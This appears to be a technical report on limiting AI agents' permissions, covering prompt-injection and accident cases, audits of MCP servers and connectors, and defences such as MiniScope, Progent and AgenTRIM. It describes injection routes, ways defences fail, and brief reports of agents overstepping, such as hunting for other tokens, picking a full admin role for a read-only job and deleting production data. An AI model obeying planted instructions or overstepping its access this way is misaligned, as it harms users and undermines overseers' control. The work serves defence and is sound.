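For each case, the table shows whether it would have helped to remove a permission the task did not need, and whether it would have helped to pass the model only the fields the task needed. If an answer includes a source's name, the finder or vendor recommended or adopted that measure. All other answers, including the entire last column, are inferences from the facts of the case.

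| Case | Kind | Removing an unneeded permission | Passing on only the needed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP, 2025 | Demonstration | Yes: access to the public repository only (Invariant Labs) | No: the user wanted the issues read |
| GitLost, 2026 | Demonstration | Yes: no access to private repositories (Noma, in InfoQ) | No: a reply depends on the issue's text |
| Supabase MCP, 2025 | Demonstration | Yes for this route: read-only access. Other leaks remain possible | Yes if the list needs only ticket numbers and dates; no if it needs the messages |
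| EchoLeak, 2025 | Demonstration | Partly: no outside links, but the broad read access is the product's purpose | No for open questions about mail |
| Cline, 2026 | Real attack | Yes, if the agent was the way in: no shell or file-writing tools (Khan) | No: the title itself could carry the instructions |
| Meta's support assistant, 2026 | Real attack | Yes: no power over accounts the requester has not proved to own | No: the attackers typed the request |
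| PocketOS, 2026 | Accident | Yes: a token limited to web domains | Possibly: the agent found the token in a file unrelated to its task |
| Replit, 2025 | Accident | Yes: no access to the production database (Masad, in Fortune) | No: the fault was not in what the agent read |
| Vuppala's test agent | Accident | Yes: a connection that can only check access (Biometric Update) | No: the prompt was a remark in conversation |
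| Settings file | Accident | Yes: one credential per file, and no access to the rest | Yes for the file; the environment variables would need the same treatment |

Narrower permissions would have helped at least partly in all ten cases, assuming that the agent was the intruder's way into Cline. Parsing would clearly have helped in only one, the settings file, and possibly in the Supabase and PocketOS cases. This is partly because agents that answer issues or search mail have to read free text, and a parser that passes on that text also passes on any attack in it. Even a parser that kept only an issue's title would not have protected Cline. Parsing works better when the task needs a value, such as a token or a ticket number. In the settings-file case, the program could even have attached the token to the call itself, so that the model never saw any credential.

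The many "yes" answers make least privilege look more effective than it is, because the right permission is easy to identify after the damage is done. To set the right permissions in advance, someone at PocketOS would have had to know that a token for web domains could delete storage, and an organisation using GitHub's workflows would have had to decide that no reply would ever require access to a private repository.

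People also find ways around a restriction. In another incident that NordLayer reported, a company's MCP connection did not let an assistant read certain internal pages. An employee asked whether a new access token would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it would. The employee could therefore still grant the assistant access through another tool.

### How much cases can prove

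The Cline theft is a single case, but it is enough to show that an agent with read-only access to the code can endanger a release, a risk that a maintainer might reasonably have missed before. Khan's report explained how this could happen. He reproduced the first step on a copy of the repository, where the injection worked in every attempt. This is strong evidence about one configuration, but it doesn't establish a success rate for agents in general.

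Cases cannot establish how often such failures occur. Researchers choose the set-up for a demonstration and have little reason to publish failed attempts. Several, including Invariant Labs and NordLayer, sell products that address the problem they found. Accidents become public only when somebody discloses them, and the people involved may disagree about the cause. When the Swedish edition of the television show *The Challenge* lost its finished season, a newspaper's sources blamed an AI agent with access to the production server. The broadcaster's investigation, however, attributed the loss to "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

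Collecting more cases does not give a failure rate. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. If each case involved a different agent, the rate would be nearly 2% among 10,000 agents but about one in 53,000 among 10 million. Calculating the rate would require the number of agents in use and an estimate of how many accidents nobody reported.

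## Auditing deployed agents: permissions held against permissions needed

An audit, unlike a collection of incidents, starts from a known set of agents. For each agent, the auditor lists the permissions it holds and works out which of them its job requires. The remaining permissions are excess. They are not harmful in themselves, but an organisation can usually remove them without affecting the agent's work.

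### What MCP servers can do

MCP servers are fairly easy to study because the code for many is public. In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) scanned 2,562 servers listed on MCP Market, a public directory. Their program parsed the code and searched it for functions that access four kinds of resource. It found network functions in 1,438 servers (56%), system functions, such as those that start another program, in 1,237 (48%), file functions in 613 (24%) and memory functions in 25 (1%).

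These counts show what the servers can do, but not whether they need to do it. Li and colleagues single out as risky one server that manages a blog by copying files and running Git, a program that tracks versions of files. Publishing that kind of blog may well require both. The counts also leave out permissions that the code never uses. MCP servers typically run on the user's computer with few restrictions, so a server that never opens a file may still be able to open any of them.

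Li and colleagues' conclusion that less popular servers tend to contain riskier operations is based on a table that almost certainly counts servers, although it labels them "API calls". The totals add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers in the study. Servers with ten GitHub stars or fewer (a rough measure of popularity) account for 1,837 of these, far more than any other group, because most servers are unpopular. Dividing by group size reverses the conclusion for system functions.

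| GitHub stars | Servers | Servers using system functions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 834 | 45% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 238 | 47% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 112 | 68% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 47 | 43 | 91% |
| Over 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

This is probably because popular servers are larger programs, and a scan is more likely to find at least one system function in a larger program. It doesn't mean that popular servers are more dangerous.

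### Connectors that request more than they use

Measuring excess permissions requires working out which permissions are needed. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) did this in *MiniScope* for connectors, the ready-made links through which ChatGPT and Claude reach services such as Gmail. They recorded the scopes each connector requests when a user links an account and the actions it offers the model, then calculated the smallest set of scopes that would permit those actions. They compared the two sets of scopes by counting the methods (single operations that a service offers to outside programs) each set allows. Six of the nine connectors requested more than they needed.

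| Connector | Methods allowed by the requested scopes | Methods allowed by the smallest sufficient scopes | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 | 19 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 | 19 |
| Claude, Google Drive (labelled "Google Storage" in the results) | 45 | 27 | 18 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 | 3 |

Some of this excess is serious. ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors advertised only read access, but their scopes also let them change and delete messages and events. Claude's Google Drive connector had an optional scope that similarly exceeded its advertised read access, letting it change and delete files. ChatGPT's Dropbox connector could see a user's collaborators, which its listed actions did not require. The ChatGPT and Claude connectors for Notion, a note-taking service, both requested access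 to all 32 of its methods, although Claude's needed nearly all of them. Users approve these permissions once, when linking the account, and are not prompted again for later calls.

The vendors may have changed their connectors since Zhu and colleagues checked them. A count of methods also gives the same weight to reading a setting as to deleting a message. The smallest sufficient set covers everything the connector can do, which is more than any single request needs; finding the due date on an invoice, for example, doesn't require 32 Gmail methods.

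Excess permission is common in ordinary software too. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, which are small programs that a cloud company runs on demand. The median was nine permissions held and one needed, and 47.7% of the applications held more than they needed. The mean was 683 held and 2.4 needed. The mean number held was so high largely because developers had used wildcards, which grant every permission of a given type. An application's needs can be inferred in this way because its code is fixed, unlike an agent's task.

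### Why developers leave permissions broad

For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents for users. Nine described access control for their agents. Some gave the agent the same data permissions as the person using it, while others blocked combinations of tools, such as a confidential sales database with a web search. Eight developers had limited which tools the agent could reach or how it could use them.

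Nine in 35 is not an adoption rate, because Lee and colleagues asked each developer to analyse only one risk that their team had tried to reduce, and some may have had access controls that never came up. But everyone in the sample had already worked on the risks of agents and worked for the same large company, which has an AI ethics board, so developers elsewhere may do less.

The interviews are more useful for showing why developers find it hard to reduce risk. Twenty-two of the developers said that reducing risk added engineering work, and 12 described a trade-off with the agent's performance. One said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Fifteen had little control over some risks because another team had built the component or they considered the risk somebody else's responsibility. An auditor may therefore find an excessive permission that nobody on the agent's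 own team can change.

### How often users refuse a request

When permissions are broad, the last check is often a prompt that asks the user to approve a call. The best field data come from Anthropic, on its coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

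Most permission requests are probably harmless, and users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Stronger evidence of carelessness comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier prompts.

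The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated check. These are good reasons to doubt that the figure would be 13.6% in real work, but they don't explain the fall during a session, because the testers had just as little at stake at the beginning.

For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices gave such approvals more often than those who did not. The answers were self-reported and the sample was not representative, but developers have little reason to exaggerate their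 own inattention.

An auditor reading approval logs cannot assume that 500 approvals of a tool mean 500 tasks needed it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and that a permission system should not treat it as a stable preference. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task.

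### How to carry out an audit

An auditor lists the agent's tools, establishes what each one does, records what its credential permits, and compares these findings with the task and the logs. The developer then removes or narrows anything excessive and retests the tasks.

The list should come from both the code and a running agent, because either can miss something. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested a scanner on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The scanner detected all nine when it ran them, but only the two written in Python when it read their code. The other seven were written in JavaScript, which its parser could not handle properly. Because every server was vulnerable, the test could not reveal false alarms.

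The list should also include credentials that no tool uses but the agent could find, like the token behind the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic describes a similar case from its incident log, in which an agent got a login error and began searching environment variables and settings files for other tokens.

Next, the auditor has to find out what each tool does, because its description is only the author's claim. This means reading the code where possible, then calling the tool in an isolated test account and recording what changes. The auditor needs to log the tool's output as well as the files it opens, the addresses it contacts and the messages it sends.

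An audit of an agent's credentials should first establish whose identity the agent uses. Michael Scott, the head of security at the data-security vendor Immuta, starts there, according to Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. He argues that an agent should have less access than the person it works for, and that its access should end when the work does. Asked how often agents have permissions they shouldn't, he says only that it is "not uncommon". That is an opinion from a vendor with an interest in the matter, not a count, but the two limits he proposes are sensible.

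Scope names are a poor guide to what the scopes allow. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading events permits fewer methods than the scope for reading public events, although the names suggest the opposite. Zhu and colleagues also found that more than one scope can authorise 24 of the calendar's 37 methods. An auditor therefore has to look up every method in the service's documentation, or use software such as MiniScope's solver, which picks the smallest sufficient set of scopes.

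Auditors can compare an agent's permissions with its task, which determines what the agent should need, and with its logs, which record what it did. Where the two differ, someone who knows the job has to decide which is right.

Developers can narrow an agent's permissions by restricting the tool, its arguments or the credential. A developer who removes a tool should also remove the permission behind it. An agent should not make these changes unsupervised. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, but it chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. An automated check stopped Claude.

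The final tests should include ordinary tasks and attempts to do what the audit ruled out. A model may act differently on each run, so one success proves little. Developers should also check whether the agent now uses a broader tool in place of a narrow one they removed.

Audits need repeating. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that servers request more scopes as they add features, but nobody withdraws those scopes when the features are removed. It doesn't measure how often this happens, but the mechanism is simple enough that a new server version or a new tool is a good reason to audit again.

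### Automating the inventory

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) automates the first part of this procedure. Its offline phase, which runs before deployment, produces a checked list of tools with a risk label for each. The system also filters tools while the agent runs.

The system first parses the agent's main script and every local file it imports, looking for the usual ways of declaring a tool. It also follows settings that point to MCP servers. This produces a list of candidate tools, T₀, which may contain mistakes. If the code is unavailable, the system prompts the agent to list its own tools.

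The second stage tests each candidate tool. A language model writes a request designed to make the agent use that tool, and the system runs the agent in a controlled environment. Ordinary code then checks the execution trace, a record of the calls the agent made. If the tool appears in the trace, it stays on the list, and a language model writes a new description of it from its observed inputs and outputs. The checked list is T₁ = V(T₀), where V is this test.

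The third stage searches for tools that the parser missed. A language model looks at T₁ and suggests what else the agent might have. An agent that can list, read and send mail, for example, might also be able to delete it. If G(T₁) is the set of suggestions, the system tests them in the same way and adds those that pass:

T = T₁ ∪ V(G(T₁)).

Finally, a language model labels each tool as low or high risk. By default, only tools that make lasting changes are high risk, but an organisation can set a different rule and often should. Betser and colleagues acknowledge that reading medical records or confidential files can also be high risk. Most of the attacks that succeeded against their full system only instructed the agent to visit a web page, which it could do with a tool labelled low risk.

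In tests on 500 agent configurations, each with a random selection from a pool of 20 tools, the offline phase had a precision of 1.0, meaning every tool on the final lists was real. Its recall was 0.997, so the lists included 99.7% of the tools the agents had. The system also found every tool in six agents from other sources, including the four AgentDojo workplaces.

The number 500 makes this test look larger than it is, because the same 20 tools appeared repeatedly in different combinations. Four were for Gmail, two for databases, two for web searches and five for mathematics, and the other seven included a random number generator. Betser and colleagues assembled the pool themselves, so they knew every correct answer. The result shows that the method works on tools declared in familiar ways in code that the parser can read. A company with 200 tools from 15 suppliers could get a different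 result.

In further tests, removing the second stage lowered precision to 0.357, and the system listed about 3.5 non-existent tools for every real one. When a language model judged the candidates in place of the trace check, recall was 0.816. When the system kept the trace check but started from the agent's own account of its tools, recall was 0.938. This method is useful for an auditor without access to the code, but it misses about one tool in 16.

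The search for hidden tools was much weaker. Betser and colleagues gave agents all 20 tools, then deleted some from the parser's list to simulate out-of-date code. The search recovered about two of the missing tools, whether 10 or 15 were missing. When given a list of tools to check for, it recovered more than 90% of the missing tools in the test with 10 missing, but that list included all 20 of the agents' tools. An auditor who suspects that an agent has undocumented tools should get the list of connected servers and credentials from the people who run the system rather than expect a model to guess them.

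Rewriting tool descriptions also improves security. In one set of tests, agents could choose a malicious tool or any of five legitimate ones that did the same job, and the malicious tool's flattering description led them to choose it far more often than chance. After the rewrite, its share fell towards the one in six expected from random choice. In another set of tests, hidden instructions in a tool's description made the agent call other tools, and the rewrite reduced the success rate of these attacks to zero.

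The first of those tests also exposed a limit that Betser and colleagues do not discuss. Their malicious tools secretly copied a protected system file. The new description of the malicious weather tool said only that it retrieves weather information for a location. This was accurate about the tool's inputs and outputs but omitted the copying, which an auditor would most want to know about. An execution trace records the calls between the agent and its tools, so it can miss what a tool does internally.

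### Auditing the invoice assistant

Suppose the assistant with twelve tools now has the permanent job of finding the due date on each supplier's invoice and putting it in the user's calendar. Its mail credential permits reading, sending and deleting. Its calendar credential covers every calendar the user can edit, and its file credential permits reading and sharing anything in storage. The auditor has a log of the last 100 invoices. The figures below are invented.

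| Tool | Tasks that used it | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_email | 100 | Narrow | Search only the invoice folder, and return no opening lines |
| read_email | 100 | Narrow | Open only messages in that folder |
| send_email | 0 | Remove | The job involves no replies |
| delete_email | 0 | Remove | The job never requires deleting mail |
| search_events | 12 | Keep | Finds an existing entry for the same invoice |
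| create_event | 100 | Narrow | Write only to the user's own calendar, with no participants |
| delete_event | 1 | Remove | The user can delete an outdated entry |
| search_files | 9 | Remove | The assistant was looking for copies of invoices it already had |
| read_file | 0 | Narrow | Open only attachments to the current message |
| share_file | 0 | Remove | The job involves no sharing |
| search_web | 0 | Remove | The due date comes from the supplier's message |
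| fetch_page | 2 | Remove | Both messages already contained the due date |

An audit based only on the log would have decided differently on four tools. It would have kept delete_event, search_files and fetch_page, because the assistant used them, and removed read_file, because the assistant didn't use it. Removing fetch_page is important even though AgenTRIM's default rule would classify it as low risk, because private data can leak through it.

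The developer then issues new credentials. The mail credential can only read, and a separate one covers attachments if the mail service requires it. The assistant no longer has access to stored files. If the calendar service uses one scope for adding and deleting entries, the credential will still permit deletion, so the program itself must refuse deletion calls. If the mail service has no scope for a single folder, the program must also refuse calls to read mail outside the invoice folder.

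The five remaining tools reach less private data than before and have no obvious way to send it out, although the assistant's answer to the user could still contain a link. An attacker can still send a convincing invoice with a false date.

For the final test, the developer runs the assistant on old invoices, including one with its due date in an attachment and one that corrects an earlier invoice. The developer also asks it to forward a message and to invite somebody to an event. The program should refuse both requests. Then the developer tries to send a message with the assistant's mail credential, without involving the model. If the mail service accepts the message, the credential still has permission to send mail, even though the audit removed the tool.

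### Tools that are rarely needed

The log had no record of read_file, but that is weak evidence that the assistant can do without it. If a task needs a tool with probability p, and tasks are independent, the chance that the tool never appears in a log of n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose one invoice in 100 has its due date only in an attachment. The chance that a log of 100 invoices contains no such case is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 300 invoices it is about 5%. A job that comes up once a year, such as closing the accounts, may not appear in a three-month log.

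Betser and colleagues call it "insufficient agency" when an agent lacks a tool its task requires or fails to use it. The resulting failure may be hard to notice. An assistant without read_file might report that it found no due date, or it might enter the email's date in the calendar instead.

An auditor can reduce this risk by asking the people who do the job about exceptions, and by examining tasks that failed or that a person had to finish. Whether to keep a rarely used tool then depends on what happens without it and on the worst it could do. Without read_file, the user may miss a payment, whereas removing delete_event only leaves an old entry in the calendar until the user deletes it. Once the developer restricts read_file to attachments of the current message, it also exposes little that the assistant could not already see.

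Some rarely needed tools, such as one that restores a database from a backup, are too dangerous to leave connected. The operator can grant access for a single task and withdraw it afterwards. A person usually has to approve the request, and the experiment with paid testers suggests that people miss most dangerous commands even early in a session. The temporary permission should therefore be as narrow as a permanent one, for example by covering one database and expiring after an hour.

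## Experiments that restrict the tool set

An audit sets an agent's permissions once, so they have to cover everything the job may involve. Several research systems set narrower limits for each request or each step of a task. They differ mainly in what decides the limits: a language model, a solver that calculates the smallest sufficient permissions, a list of rules, or a check that runs again at every step. Most of the results on attacks come from AgentDojo and GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

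### A model picks the tools in advance

Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple tool filter as one of their defences on AgentDojo. Before the agent starts work and reads any tool output, the program prompts the model to name the tools the task needs, given the user's request and the full list of tools. The program then removes the rest. If the user wants a summary of some emails, the model might keep only the tool for reading them.

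Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 7.5% of cases with the filter and in roughly half without a defence (Debenedetti and colleagues give 48% in one set of results and 58% in another). The filter does well on AgentDojo because many user tasks only require reading, while the attacker needs a tool that sends, pays or changes something.

The filter cannot help when the tools for the user's task are also enough for the attack, which is true of 17% of the test cases. That share suggests a limit for any defence that only keeps or removes whole tools. If the filter stopped every attack in the other 83% of cases, and attacks in the remaining 17% succeeded at the usual rate of 48 to 58%, the overall attack success rate would be between 8 and 10%. The measured rate was slightly lower, so a better choice of tools would probably not have stopped many more attacks. This estimate is rough, because attacks in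 the 17% may be easier or harder than average.

The filter also fails when nobody can list the necessary tools in advance, for example when an invoice's due date turns out to be in an attachment. Debenedetti and colleagues describe another weakness that AgentDojo does not test. If a user gives an agent several tasks in one session, planted instructions can stay in the context until a later task re-enables the tool the attacker needs.

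The filter's effect on legitimate tasks is less clear. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, report that it reduced attack success on GPT-4o from 57.69% to 6.84% and benign utility from 83.02% to 73.13%. The ten-point drop in utility may not be due to the filter, because the two figures probably come from different experiments. The filter's utility under attack, 56.28%, matches the original AgentDojo results of Debenedetti and colleagues to the second decimal, which suggests that Bhagwatkar and colleagues reused the published figures for the filter. Debenedetti and colleagues measured a benign utility of only 69.00% for GPT-4o without a defence, and 73.13% would be a small gain over that.

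Betser and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because they ran GPT-4o in the same set-up five times each with and without the filter. Attack success fell from 24.3% to 4.6%. Benign utility fell from 71.1% to 62.8%, which means the agent completed about 12% fewer tasks. Nearly all the loss was in three of the four workplaces. In the travel workplace, the agent did slightly better with the filter, though by little more than the variation between runs.

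### A solver calculates the permissions

MiniScope, which Zhu and colleagues also used to audit connectors, limits scopes instead of tools. It sits between the agent and the user's accounts and holds the credentials, so the agent never receives them. The agent begins with no access and submits its planned calls for each request. MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes that permits those calls and asks the user to approve any new ones. The user can refuse a scope or allow it once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope then checks every call against the approved scopes.

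MiniScope compares scopes by using the service's public documentation to look up the methods each one permits. If scope B permits everything that scope A does and more, MiniScope places A below B in a hierarchy. Google Calendar's scopes form a single tree with five levels, while most of Dropbox's and Slack's stand alone.

The calculation is an integer linear programme, a standard way of finding the cheapest combination of yes-or-no choices that meets a list of conditions. Each scope v has a variable x_v, which is 1 if the solver selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't. Each scope also has a cost, which is the number of methods it permits. The solver minimises

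Σ cost(v) · x_v

on the condition that, for every call in the plan, it selects at least one scope that permits the call. If the user has already granted a scope, its variable stays at 1.

Suppose the invoice assistant plans two calls to a hypothetical calendar service that has 12 methods and four scopes. One call searches for an existing entry, and the other creates a new entry.

| Scope | Methods it permits | Cost |
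|---|---|---|
| Read | Search entries, read an entry, list calendars, read settings | 4 |
| Add | Create an entry, copy an entry, import entries, create an entry from text | 4 |
| Manage | Search entries, read an entry, create an entry, edit an entry, delete an entry | 5 |
| Full | All 12 | 12 |

The solver selects Manage alone because it covers both the search and the new entry at a weight of 5. Taking the smallest scope for each call would mean Read for the search and Add for the new entry, at a total weight of 8.

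The solver's answer, Manage, permits fewer methods than Read and Add together, but one of them is deletion, which neither Read nor Add permits. The smallest set of methods is therefore not always the safest. Zhu and colleagues let developers change the costs. If deletion counted as five methods instead of one, Manage would cost 9, and the solver would select Read and Add. Earlier approvals also affect the answer. If the user had already granted Read, Add would cost 4 and Manage would cost 5, so the solver would select Add.

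Zhu and colleagues tested whether language models could do the same calculation. They generated requests for ten real services with 32 to 247 methods each. For each request, they gave a model the plan and a list of which scopes permit which methods. Three proprietary models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) found the optimal scopes in 70 to 83% of cases. Two open models, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B, did so in 20 to 34%.

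The proprietary models rarely chose too little access, except on Outlook's mail and calendar. They more often chose too much, especially when the scopes formed a deep tree or the plan covered several services. For multi-service plans, Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices permitted an average of 1.47 times as many methods as the solver's, and GPT-5's permitted 1.12 times as many.

MiniScope scores 100% on this test by definition, because the solver's answer counts as optimal. The result is still a good reason not to ask a model to do a calculation that ordinary software does exactly. But Zhu and colleagues did not measure an attack success rate, so their results don't show how many attacks MiniScope stops.

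The solver is also fast. Across all the tests, MiniScope added 1 to 6% to the running time. Requests that involved several services took an average of 5.23 seconds with MiniScope and 4.91 seconds without it. When GPT-5 chose the scopes, these requests took 20.5 seconds and cost about six cents more each. These figures exclude the time users spend answering prompts.

To estimate how often those prompts would appear, Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests with four kinds of user. One always chose "allow once", another always chose "always allow", and a third granted permanent access only for reading. The fourth was a language model instructed to be careful about security. Depending on the user, 18 to 60% of requests led to a prompt. The language model received about a quarter as many prompts as it would have if each method had needed separate approval, because one scope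 covers many methods.

MiniScope's security depends on how people answer those prompts. The solver takes the agent's plan as given, so if planted instructions add a step, it also calculates the smallest permissions needed for that step. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to answer an email about a film night, and the email contains planted instructions to delete it afterwards. MiniScope then asks the user for full access to the mailbox, which a careful user would refuse. Tests with simulated users cannot show how many real users would notice, and Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that many would not.

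MiniScope does not prevent an agent from misusing a scope that the user has granted. For example, an agent with permission to send mail can send it to anyone. Zhu and colleagues chose this coarse level because asking about each recipient would mean many more prompts. They suggest that a later version could read the recipient from the plan and restrict the permission to that person.

### Rules that cover the arguments

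*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts a call's arguments as well as the choice of tool. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions. For example, a rule might allow create_event only when the participant list is empty. Rules that forbid a call take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. It can then stop the agent, ask the user, or tell the agent why it blocked the call so that the agent can try something else.

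Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and the list of tools, before it has read any outside text. As the agent works, the model also proposes updates. It first decides whether a tool call might justify an update, without seeing what the tool returned, and only then reads the output and drafts new rules.

Since that output may contain planted instructions, a separate program compares the new rules with the old ones. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that the policy P allows. An update to P′ is a narrowing if

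A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and it takes effect automatically. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical statement can be true, makes the comparison. A planted instruction may fool the model that drafts the rules, but it cannot make an expansion pass for a narrowing.

The table shows how this could work for the invoice assistant.

| Event | Change to the rules | Type | Result |
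|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Allow search_email for "invoice", read_email for any message, and create_event without participants | First policy | Takes effect |
| The search finds the printing firm's message | Allow read_email only for that message | Narrowing | Takes effect |
| Planted text asks the agent to forward mail | Allow send_email | Expansion | Needs approval |
| The due date is in an attachment | Allow read_file for the attachment | Expansion | Needs approval |

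In the last two rows, the solver classifies both updates as expansions but cannot distinguish the one that serves the user from the one that serves an attacker. Shi and colleagues let the developer decide how the system handles expansions. It can approve them all, refuse them all, apply different rules to different tools, or ask a person.

Automatic narrowing can also help an attacker. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice, and the first policy allows a payment to any account because the model doesn't yet have the account number. The assistant then reads a fraudulent invoice. An update that limits payments to the account on that invoice narrows the policy, so it takes effect without approval, and the policy then allows payments only to the attacker. Shi and colleagues do not discuss this case, but they exclude attacks that stay within the privileges the task needs.

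On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the system reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little change in utility. On Agent Security Bench, a second set of simulated attacks, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures there involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust reduced the rate to zero.

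In their main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. They also tried other settings on AgentDojo. When they kept the first policy unchanged throughout the task, the attack success rate was 2.5%, so nearly all of the protection came from rules that the model wrote before it read any outside text. The tool filter has the same advantage, but Progent's first policy also sets conditions on arguments, which may explain why Progent did better than the filter in the same tests. Refusing every expansion made attacks slightly less successful than approving every one. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded.

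That last result assumes a reviewer who examines each rule and removes anything inappropriate, and most users are probably less thorough. Users would have few decisions to make, since only 6% of updates were expansions, but a long task can involve many updates. If a task had five updates, each with an independent 6% chance of being an expansion, the chance of at least one prompt would be 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27%.

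*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's handwritten policies are prone to error, that the system leaves text answers unprotected, and that instructions planted in tool output could lead an update to relax the rules. The solver now addresses the third problem, but only if somebody refuses the bad expansions, so the setting that approves every expansion is still vulnerable.

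The system also worked with other models and agent software. Only 6.8% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded without a defence, and 0.5% succeeded with one. Around 1% of attacks succeeded against agents built with LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two common development kits, and against OpenHands, a finished agent product. For OpenHands, Shi and colleagues ran the rules in a separate program between the agent and its tools. This requires no change to the agent, but it cannot control built-in tools that bypass that program.

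Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested using a second model, instead of rules, to limit tool arguments. Before each call, this model reads the user's task and removes any information from the arguments that the task doesn't need. On AgentDojo, this reduced attack success from 57.69% to 18.15%, mainly by stopping the theft of personal data. It also reduced benign utility from 83.02% to 70.01%, because the second model sometimes removed information that the tool needed.

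### Access that changes at each step

AgenTRIM's inventory phase is part of the audit, but it also has a phase that runs while the agent works and uses the inventory's risk labels. At each step, the model proposes one or more calls, and the system chooses which tools to expose based on those calls.

| The model proposes | Exposed tool set |
|---|---|
| Only low-risk tools | All low-risk tools |
| Only high-risk tools | Exactly the tools it proposed |
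| A mixture | All low-risk tools, while the high-risk calls wait for a later step |

This is less restrictive than it sounds. Suppose the invoice assistant reads a message with planted instructions and proposes a single call to send_email. Every tool it has proposed is high-risk, so the rule exposes exactly that tool. In the notation of Betser and colleagues, the system runs a call to tool t at step k if

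t ∈ T_k and J_k = 1,

where T_k is the exposed tool set and J_k is the verdict of a second model that judges high-risk calls. Since the rule has just set T_k to the proposed tools, the first condition is always true here. Only the judge stands between the attacker and the mailbox.

Betser and colleagues' rule exposes a high-risk tool only after the model has requested it, so the agent is almost guaranteed to use a high percentage of the high-risk tools exposed. They report 100% and present this as a strength, taking it to mean that no dangerous tool is available unnecessarily. But the figure would be just as high if an attacker had prompted the requests.

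The judge decides from a short summary of the task's progress and does not see the agent's reasoning. The summary starts as the user's request. After each step, another model rewrites it from the request, the calls so far and what the tools returned, so an attacker's text in a tool's output can reach the judge through the summary. If the summary presents the attacker's goal as part of the task, the judge may approve a call that serves that goal. Betser and colleagues tested five standard ways of wording an injection, all aimed at the agent rather than the summary.

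The system worked well against those attacks. The table shows its results beside those of the tool filter, which Betser and colleagues ran in the same set-up. All figures are averages of five runs with GPT-4o.

| Workplace | Attack success: no defence | Tool filter | AgenTRIM | Benign utility: no defence | Tool filter | AgenTRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 13.4% | 1.6% | 0% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 76.5% |
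| Travel | 6.6% | 4.6% | 0% | 74.0% | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Banking | 36.5% | 11.4% | 0.9% | 78.7% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Slack | 56.4% | 4.0% | 12.7% | 80.8% | 66.2% | 80.0% |
| Total | 24.3% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 71.1% | 62.8% | 77.1% |

A judge's biggest advantage over the tool filter is in banking, where the tools for the user's task are often enough to carry out the attack. If the user wants to pay a bill, the filter has to leave a payment tool in place, but a judge can still refuse a payment that doesn't fit the task.

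The simpler filter did better than AgenTRIM in the Slack workplace. Slack includes the attack that only asks the agent to visit a web page, which succeeded against AgenTRIM in about half of the 21 tasks. The filter removes the web tool whenever the task doesn't need it. Across all the other test cases, only about three to five attacks succeeded against AgenTRIM in each run.

Developers could label the web tool as high-risk, but they can't label every tool that way, because the agent completed far fewer tasks when Betser and colleagues did so. When they treated every tool as low-risk, so that the judge never ran, attack success rose sharply, which is good evidence that the judge provides much of the protection. Removing the judge alone also made attacks more successful, as did removing the summary.

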